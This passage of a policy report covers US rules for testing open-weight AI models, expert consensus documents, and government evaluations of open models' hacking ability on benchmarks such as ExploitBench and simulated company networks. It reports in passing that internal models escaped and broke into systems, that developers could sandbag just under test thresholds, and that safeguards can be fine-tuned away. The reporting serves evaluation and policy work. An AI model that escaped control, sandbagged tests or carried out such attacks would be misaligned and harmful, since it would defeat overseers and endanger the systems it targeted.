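Participation was voluntary, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. Executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI had delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework, and two versions of Anthropic's Mythos model had already been shut down.

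The exemption may have been temporary from the start. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency that drew on American media, noted that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities increased sharply. PYMNTS later reported preparations to include powerful ones. American open-weight models were therefore probably exempt in early August, but whether they still were in December is uncertain without the text of the framework and any amendments.

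There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. If NTIA's early-warning argument is right, tests of those closed models should reveal a dangerous ability before an open-weight model acquires it. Testing American open models would also miss the most capable open-weight models, which are Chinese, because the framework covers only American developers. It could slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors.

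But an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it before the weights come out. Testing a closed model shows that an ability exists, but not whether a particular open-weight model has it or how easily a user could remove that model's safeguards. The exemption probably made little difference to the danger in August 2026, when the strongest American open models were well behind Moonshot's. It would make much more difference if an American company caught up.

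### The September accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the promises legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

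The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

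None of the published terms mentions open weights, and nothing the White House has announced suggests that the accord changed the exemption. The government examines certain models before release under the August framework, whereas under the accord companies supervise themselves and pay someone to check.

The accord could still affect open-weight models because it applies to companies however they release their models. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published weights, so their auditors could ask how each company decides that a model is safe to release, though nothing published so far requires them to. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company can monitor that on its own computers, but not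 on the computers of people who have downloaded a model. Neither Thinking Machines, which makes the strongest American open-weight model, nor any Chinese company has signed the accord.

### Who was heard, and what outsiders can check

Biden's order named companies, academics, civil society and other stakeholders as participants, while Trump's order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned researchers only as possible recipients of some test results. Officials may have consulted others informally, but outsiders cannot check because the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework. It is unclear how many of the companies consulted mainly publish open weights. The three companies the framework was most likely to affect earn most of their money from closed models.

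An open call gives large companies more influence than small groups, which often can't pay staff to write long submissions within 30 days. But NTIA posted the comments on a public website, and the notes in its report cite commenters by name. Readers who disagree with the report can look up the arguments NTIA relied on and find the comments that contradicted them.

In 2026 the White House published the June order in full and posted the December deadlines on X, but it kept the August framework secret. The public therefore knows that Google must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but cannot confirm whether the government wants to test open-weight models before their release.

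Some of this secrecy has a good reason. If the hacking tests were public, a developer could train a model to do well on them or deliberately keep its score just below the threshold. Attackers could also learn which abilities worried the government most. But none of this explains why officials could not say publicly whether open-weight models are covered.

Dissent is easier to trace in the 2024 process, but only among outsiders. NTIA consulted the State Department and other agencies on its report, which records no disagreement among them about open weights. NTIA also took no vote, unlike the flu board in 2012, so readers can see who argued for restrictions but not how officials weighed their arguments.

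Almost everything known about disagreement in 2026 comes from the press. Trump said he disliked parts of the draft order, and executives reportedly did too. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, mentions months of reported debate inside the administration, with concern about AI-assisted hacking on one side. These accounts show that people disagreed and that the order became narrower, but not who asked for the open-weights exemption, whether any agency opposed it, or what evidence either side used.

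Officials finished the framework in about 60 days through the closed process, while NTIA needed five months after its request for comment. The comparison is a little unfair, since NTIA was studying a whole field and the officials in 2026 were designing one testing scheme. A government could combine the two approaches by consulting openly on the thresholds and planned responses, then testing individual models quickly and in private. That is close to what NTIA recommended in 2024.

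## What do experts already agree on?

Experts agree that nobody can recall published weights, that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's, and that open models bring real benefits, especially to people who could not afford to train their own. They also largely agree on how a developer should decide whether to release an open model. They have not agreed on how much risk is too much, and some of their joint statements are vague enough for people with opposite views to sign. Two documents record most of what they agree on: the International AI Safety Report, which many governments back, and a statement from a private meeting in Italy in April 2024.

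### A scientific report that governments asked for

In November 2023, countries attending the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), drew on 96 experts. Two shorter updates followed that year, and the second edition appeared in February 2026, just before an AI summit in India.

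Governments take part mainly by nominating a panel that comments on drafts. For the first edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member. Some members were scientists, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries, the original 30 minus the United States. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Their reasons are unclear.

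The panel cannot overrule the writers. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel comments on a combined draft, along with a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. Any consensus it describes is therefore the writers' judgement of where the field stands, made without a vote after many people have had a chance to object.

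The writers also do not recommend policies. This probably makes it easier for governments that regulate AI very differently to support the same document, but it leaves each of them to work out what the evidence implies. The writers break this rule at least once. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues recommend that "developers of open-weight models should not release models without evaluating risks", though few people would object to that, and it concerns companies rather than governments.

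The report describes disagreement without giving names or numbers. In 2025 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Bengio recorded that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Elsewhere the writers call the answer to a question uncertain, as they do in the 2026 edition on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Readers cannot tell from this whether most experts are unsure or whether half are confident of one answer and half of the other. The 2012 flu board gave its readers more information by publishing its vote and the minority's reasons.

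### How the report's account of open weights changed

In the 2025 edition's chapter on risks, Bengio wrote that a "high-level consensus" had emerged in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. The evidence he gave was mixed. In early studies, people using chatbots from 2023 found information on biological weapons about as successfully as people with only the internet. But several studies found that the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

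Bengio said that companies or regulators must decide how much risk they will tolerate before they use marginal risk to judge releases. Otherwise they could approve a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than what already existed, and end up with a danger they would never have accepted all at once. Experts in early 2025 agreed on judging releases by marginal risk, but Bengio noted that most research did not measure it for open models.

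In that edition, the main gap in the evidence was how open weights affect competition. Open weights help small companies build products, but they may also strengthen the large company that releases them. Other developers improve its model for free, its tools can become the industry standard, and it can recruit people who already know how to use them. Bengio expected more competition among companies that build applications but was unsure about competition among those that train the models.

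By November 2025 the emphasis had moved to safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones and catching up. It described the techniques for reducing the risks of open models as immature. For instance, fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples could reverse researchers' attempts to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

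In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues moved open weights into the chapter on managing risk. They no longer reported a consensus on marginal risk, calling it "one approach" and complex in practice. They also moved the warning about small risks adding up into the section's opening summary. They did not explain the change, which may reflect real doubts among experts or just greater care to avoid recommending a method. Either way, the 2025 consensus can't be cited as the current edition's position.

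The section on open weights no longer discusses whether they reduce the power of large companies, and the main gap is now whether safeguards on open models work against real attackers. This is partly because the editors narrowed the whole report to risks from the most capable AI, to complement a separate United Nations scientific panel that covers AI's wider effects on society. That panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Governments now have two official scientific assessments of AI, but the UN panel's has no section on open weights.

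The findings that a release cannot be reversed, that safeguards can be removed and that openness has benefits barely changed between January 2025 and February 2026. The finding about how far open models trail closed ones has dated faster. The 2026 edition, using evidence published before December 2025, put the gap at less than a year, and Casper and colleagues cite research that puts it at 6 to 12 months. Raschka estimates a much shorter gap of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but these figures come from different tests and models and do not form a single trend.

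### The Carnegie meeting

The Carnegie Endowment held a meeting over several days in Bellagio, Italy, in April 2024. In the resulting paper, which Carnegie published that July, Bateman and colleagues listed seven points of "emerging consensus" and 17 open questions. The participants signed this one text, whereas readers of the International AI Safety Report cannot tell which contributors accept which finding.

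| What they agreed | What they added |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models both have legitimate roles, and the debate is no longer between two rigid camps | A few models, especially future ones, may need a more restricted release |
| Openness is a matter of degree and involves more than weights | Publishing weights is not always necessary, or enough, to gain the benefits of openness |
| Publishing weights tends to magnify a model's good and bad effects | Real cases can differ, and other design choices may matter as much or more |
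| Release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits, with stricter testing and monitoring for more capable models | Researchers still have to work out what to compare a release with |
| No compelling evidence shows that a major AI company has released an open model that it clearly should not have | This judgement is "tentative at best", and small models need closer study |
| Release decisions rest on incomplete information, so they depend partly on values | Whoever decides should reason carefully, be consistent, explain the decision and consider more than profit |
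| Open models are not the same as open-source software | The two are connected in ways that people should study further |

Eighteen people signed, including five from organisations that develop or host models: Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, Nicklas Berild Lundblad of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. Four worked for Carnegie itself. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits, including Harvard, Princeton, RAND and Mozilla. Janet Napolitano, a professor at Berkeley, had been US secretary of homeland security.

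Bateman and colleagues state that the points are not promises by the signers or their employers. Zvyagina's signature on the point about stricter testing, for instance, did not oblige Meta to test its models more strictly.

The 17 questions fall under five headings. Four questions concern benefits and risks, including how much difference publishing weights makes. Another four cover getting better data from testing and monitoring. Three deal with thresholds for concern, three with how a country should divide responsibility for AI, and three with relations between countries.

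Better tests may not settle disputes over policy. Some people hope they will show how close a model is to a danger zone, but others expect people to keep arguing about where that zone begins, whatever the tests show. Bateman and colleagues also warn that companies with an interest in delay could keep asking for more evidence, as happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases. They advise officials to make decisions that work even when knowledge is incomplete.

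### Which factual claims have held up?

The signers were right that open and closed models would continue side by side. In August 2025 OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models, released its first open weights since 2019. The signers' claim that the two camps were fading looks weaker after the technology companies' July 2026 letter against early restrictions.

The signers also wrote that closed models sometimes carry risks that people associate with open ones. For example, closed models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's internal models also escaped and broke into companies' systems.

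The boldest of the seven points was that no major company had clearly made a mistake by releasing an open model. Bateman and colleagues extended this to any "prominent or popular" foundation model. Image generators are the best counterexample. Six months after the paper came out, Bengio reported the studies that linked the release of Stable Diffusion, a popular model, to more sexual abuse images. Modified copies of such models have since become common tools for making these images.

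The Carnegie paper did mention small models, "some specifically designed for harm", as an exception that needed attention. That exception covers many of the altered copies, but not the popular models they came from. A defender of those releases could argue that artists and researchers have gained a great deal from open image generators, so the harm alone does not show that publishing them was a mistake. But a developer could have removed more sexual images and pictures of children from the training data first. These cases seem to offer compelling evidence that a company should have acted differently.

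For language models, the claim has held up better, but partly because it is hard to disprove. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, so the lack of a proven disaster is weak evidence of safety. More than two years after the Bellagio meeting, Casper and colleagues still say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

The 2026 tests make the question more urgent but don't answer it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score on its developer's hacking test shows that a major company has published a model with a dangerous skill, but not that anyone has used the model to do serious harm. If the signers met again now, they could reasonably keep their claim for language models, but they should drop it for image generators.

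### Agreement on how to decide

The Carnegie signers, NTIA and the International AI Safety Report recommend or describe similar steps, in which a developer tests a model before publishing its weights, compares the dangers with what people can already do, and considers releasing it in stages. Bateman and colleagues call such delays "precautionary friction". Agreement on procedure is worth less than it first appears, because people can accept the same procedure and reach opposite conclusions.

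Some developers have done this, including Z.AI with its staged release of GLM-5.3. Bengio and colleagues note that before OpenAI released its open models in 2025, it retrained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Both examples are the companies' own accounts, and they do not show how common the practice is.

The Carnegie signers also wanted whoever decides on a release to explain the decision. Their reasons apply equally to government testing, but the White House's framework is secret and does not meet that standard.

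Agreeing on a procedure does not settle whether the framework should exempt American open-weight models, as it reportedly does. The Carnegie point is that testing should be stricter for more capable models and for models with a larger potential impact. Supporters of the exemption could cite capability, since the best American open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Critics could cite impact, since releasing a model's weights tends to increase it. The signers did not decide which consideration should take priority.

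Researchers have been more specific about what they want to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes misuse of open-weight models as a problem all countries share, because the risks cross borders. Its priorities include testing what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it, finding reliable ways to make models unlearn dangerous abilities, and tracing harmful models that are already circulating. Agreement is easier because countries and companies can support this research without giving up anything they want to release, though its findings could later be inconvenient for some of them.

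### Agreement on wording

Experts agree on some points mainly because the wording is vague. One sign of this is that two signers could disagree about every model ever released and still both quote the text in their favour. The Carnegie statement that some models may need a more restricted release has this problem. Bateman and colleagues write that these may include "a small number of current models" but do not name one. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away could sign the statement, and so could someone who expects the next release to be too dangerous.

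The International AI Safety Report contains similar language, mostly in the forewords by politicians. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for "responsible openness of AI models". He does not explain what would make a release irresponsible, and no government is likely to object to the phrase.

Although the statements in the Carnegie paper are vague, accepting them means rejecting both the view that every developer should publish its weights, whatever the model can do, and the view that nobody should publish any. That was some progress in 2024, when people on both sides were accusing each other of recklessness or of protecting monopolies. But the statements don't help an official who must soon decide about a particular model.

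The wording about marginal risk is more misleading because it sounds precise. People who use the term may be comparing a new model with a search engine, with existing open models, or with the best closed model, and each comparison can give a different answer. Bateman and colleagues acknowledged this when they left the choice of baseline to further research. The signers had therefore agreed to measure how much risk a release adds without settling on a baseline.

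### Did the choice of guests shape the result?

The meetings at Columbia University show how much the choice of whom to invite can matter. In October 2023, Camille François of Columbia and two colleagues with ties to Mozilla drafted an open letter arguing that openness makes AI safer. More than 1,800 people signed it. According to Columbia IGP, Columbia and Mozilla invited over 40 people from open-source start-ups, nonprofit laboratories and civil society in February 2024 to work out what "open" should mean for AI models. At a second meeting the next year, participants discussed how openness could make safety work less centralised, more culturally diverse and easier to check.

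These meetings produced useful distinctions, and François later published a framework for describing openness with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and others. They argue that people should judge safety by the whole system around a model, including its filters and the setting in which people use it. That is sensible, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control the systems other people will build around it. A group made up mostly of supporters of openness was more likely to ask how to make openness work than whether a company should keep some weights private.

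Carnegie chose a more varied group, but none of the 18 signers worked for a Chinese organisation or held a government post at the time. Several worked for organisations that had published weights, which gave them a reason to accept the claim that no major company had made a clear mistake. But the signers also included academics with no model to defend and Ganguli of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. Self-interest may have made the claim easier to agree on, but it probably does not fully explain the agreement. Outsiders also cannot see which points the group dropped because someone would not sign.

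The International AI Safety Report has a broader range of contributors. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks many such fears are exaggerated. Chinese academics also advise on it. But the companies that publish the strongest open models are largely missing. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the industry reviewers Bengio thanked in 2025, and the 2026 list includes no Chinese companies. The US government has also left the panel, so the current edition lacks two groups whose decisions matter most for open weights.

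The documents are also less independent than they look, because some of the same people worked on them. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos and Deborah Raji of Mozilla signed the Carnegie paper and then helped write the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Casper worked on both editions of that report and led the research paper on managing open-weight risks. Relying on the same knowledgeable specialists is reasonable in a small field, but when several documents endorse the same idea, such as marginal risk, readers should not count each one as a separate confirmation.

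The most convincing agreement came from people who had something to lose by it. The Carnegie signers from Meta and Hugging Face accepted that harm from open weights can be permanent and almost impossible to monitor. The signer from Anthropic accepted that open release is a "positive and enduring feature" of AI. Both sides conceded more than they needed to get a statement published, and their concessions don't depend on how marginal risk is measured.

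## What have government tests found about hacking ability?

By autumn 2026, government testers had found that the best open-weight models could write working attack code, and that one of them could occasionally take over a small simulated company network by itself. In AISI's tests, the leading open-weight model hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hacking is easier to measure than most other dangers because testers can run an attack on a practice system and see whether it works. Real attackers may also have started using these models. After hackers broke into several South Korean banks, a security firm named two open-weight models among the hackers' tools.

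### AISI's two kinds of test

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of the lag in hacking ability. It covered two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve the 18 easiest. The eight hardest would normally require someone with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and testers cap them to limit how long it works. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex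 on both easy and hard tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack unaided. Its experts build small networks and plant a chain of weaknesses in them. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

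To turn these results into a lag, AISI found the closed model that performed most like the open one and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On the short tasks, its closest match was Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the lag was four months. On the simulated networks, its closest match was Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the lag was just under seven months. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore combines the results of two different tests rather than giving a margin of error.

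AISI is more confident in the shorter figure because it has many short tasks but only a few networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway through a network lacks the skill for the next step or is unable to keep a long plan going.

In 2025, AISI privately tested open-weight models and found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shrunk since then, although the two ranges overlap slightly and the newer one is based on only two models. AISI does not know whether the lag will keep shrinking. It describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

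The open-weight models were also cheaper to run than the Opus models. At the prices their developers advertised, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. Low costs matter because an attacker who fails can try again.

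Part of that difference comes from comparing DeepSeek's model with an expensive flagship. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall ability, DeepSeek's was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Attackers who wanted only a cheap model of modest ability would therefore save much less by choosing an open-weight one, provided the closed model didn't refuse their requests.

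### Why CAISI's estimate was longer

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. AISI estimated a five-month lag for the same model on short hacking tasks.

The main reason for the difference is that CAISI was measuring something broader. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only one of the nine dealt with hacking. CAISI then combined the results using item response theory, a method that researchers developed for analysing exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

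p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the tasks of a certain difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of them.

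The closed model most like DeepSeek V4 Pro overall was GPT-5, from August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own published scores put the model level with closed models that were only about two months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted that the company's technical paper gave a lag of 3 to 6 months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained its model on the answers. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's figure for overall ability, but it is weak evidence about hacking specifically.

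CAISI and AISI agreed when they measured the same thing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, as AISI had found on its short tasks. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
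| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | At least 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
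| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

Competent government testers in the same year therefore put open-weight models anywhere from four to eight months behind. These estimates are useful only when reported with the name of the model and the kind of task.

CAISI's older reports show how quickly open-weight models improved. On Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, the original DeepSeek R1 of January 2025 solved 16.7% of the tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested that November, solved 40%. Both were far behind GPT-5, which solved 73.5%. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, also did better than both, with 49.5%, so the Chinese lead in open-weight hacking ability is quite new.

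### ExploitBench

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 relied partly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that several testers have since used. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that still has it, along with the later fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. A program then runs the attack and checks it against 16 milestones. Early milestones include reaching the faulty code and crashing V8, and later ones include reading and changing memory that should be off limits. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any instructions they like on the target.

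A model's score is the share of milestones it reaches, so a score of 50% does not mean that half its attacks worked. A model can reach many milestones across the 41 flaws without ever taking control.

| Model | CAISI, alone or with AISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4%, then 24% in a later report | 21.0% | |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 32.6% | |
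| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | | |
| GLM-5.3 | About 61%, best of three attempts | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The open-weight models in this table are the two GLM models and Kimi K3. Testers using their own set-ups got similar scores for GLM-5.2, which gives some confidence in the results, but small differences between columns mean little.

### How Kimi K3 could be months behind and half as good

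The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the public could read it before anyone could download the model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, by contrast, had come out a month after Z.AI released that model.

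Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best closed models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

The institutes did not say how many months behind Kimi K3 was, but their results allow a rough estimate. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found comparable to Opus 4.6, a model released in February. The best closed models therefore probably reached Kimi K3's level in February or later. They had passed it by April, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out, since both score higher on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 came out in July, which puts it roughly three to five months behind. This estimate assumes that models rank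 in roughly the same order on different hacking tests, which the results for GLM-5.2 only partly support.

A lag of a few months could produce such a large difference in scores because closed models had just improved very quickly. AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. An open-weight model that equalled the best closed models of March would have been only four months behind in July, but it would have lacked April's gains.

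Officials need both figures. The lag indicates how long NTIA's policymaking runway is, but not how much damage today's open-weight models could do. To judge that, officials need to know what a model can complete. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. The two most reliable closed models had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten, but an attacker with many possible targets may not need a reliable model.

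### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 closed much of that difference within weeks. Z.AI announced the model in August 2026 but held back its weights for about two weeks. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. In the company's timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 gained more from the extra four hours, which fits the earlier finding that open-weight models are weakest at long tasks.

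CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In CAISI's tests, the model scored about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench. CAISI gave it three attempts at each flaw and counted the best, so the score is a little generous compared with other testers' results.

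Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British AISI, tested GLM-5.3 in October. The model achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had achieved it on none. The whole test cost about $679, or less than $17 per flaw, according to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Tests of longer attacks also showed progress. Irregular, a private company that evaluates AI models for security risks, had found that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of one set of long attacks but could not finish any of them, according to the company's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once. This was the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's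 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag vary for much the same reasons as before. Its scores on ExploitBench are close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which came out four months earlier. But the research group Epoch AI, which combines several hacking tests into one index, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of only four months in general ability since January 2026. CAISI found the opposite with GLM-5.2, which was closer to the best closed models in hacking than overall, so it is unclear whether open-weight developers are catching up faster in hacking than in other skills.

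Government testers do not appear to have published anything on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81% in Moonshot's own test. There is no obvious sign that this test was unusually easy, since Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on it, close to the 32% that AISI and CAISI measured for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. If an independent test confirmed the 81% score, it would be a larger jump than the one from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3.

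### How a test can miss an ability

Japan's institute nearly published a badly wrong result for GLM-5.3. In its first test the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 2.80. Other testers had reported the opposite, so staff read the records. They found that on 32 of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 had never used the tool that submits an attack for marking.

The staff changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it and made sure its reasoning mode was on. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, while GLM-5.2 rose only slightly, to 3.37. Because the staff made three changes at once, they could not say which one mattered most. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are much stronger than Opus 4.8, so the result does not show that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Anthropic's best models.

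The same institute had reported on 2 October that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, but Z.AI had already released GLM-5.3, so the report was accurate about the model tested but out of date about what attackers could download. The institute published the new scores on 30 October.

Testers usually make only a modest effort to draw out an open-weight model's full ability. AISI did not adjust its set-up to suit GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it thinks its scores slightly underestimate them. An attacker can spend weeks on such adjustments and also fine-tune the model for hacking, which none of the testers tried. CAISI ran the closed models without their outer filters but left every model's trained refusals in place. A low score for an open-weight model is therefore weaker evidence about its ability than a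 high one. Japan's institute likewise warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it.

Limits on working time have a similar effect. CAISI allowed 300 messages for each flaw in ExploitBench, so a model still making progress at that point got no credit for what it might have done next. To check whether its own limit had distorted the comparison on the short tasks, AISI ran a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens for each, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. The limits may therefore hide some of what the models can do without much changing how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

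### Practice targets and real ones

Other features of the tests make the models look more dangerous than they are. The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders and no software that blocks them, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's experts also made sure there was a route through the network, which a real company's network may not have. Completing all 32 steps shows that a model can plan and persist, but not that it could get past a well-run security team.

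ExploitBench runs V8 alone, without the rest of the browser. Chrome keeps code from web pages inside a "sandbox" that prevents it from reaching the rest of the computer, so an attacker who took control of V8 would still have to escape the sandbox. The flaws in the benchmark are also public, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of them or even finished attacks. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model worked out an attack or remembered one. It also does not test whether a model can find unknown flaws.

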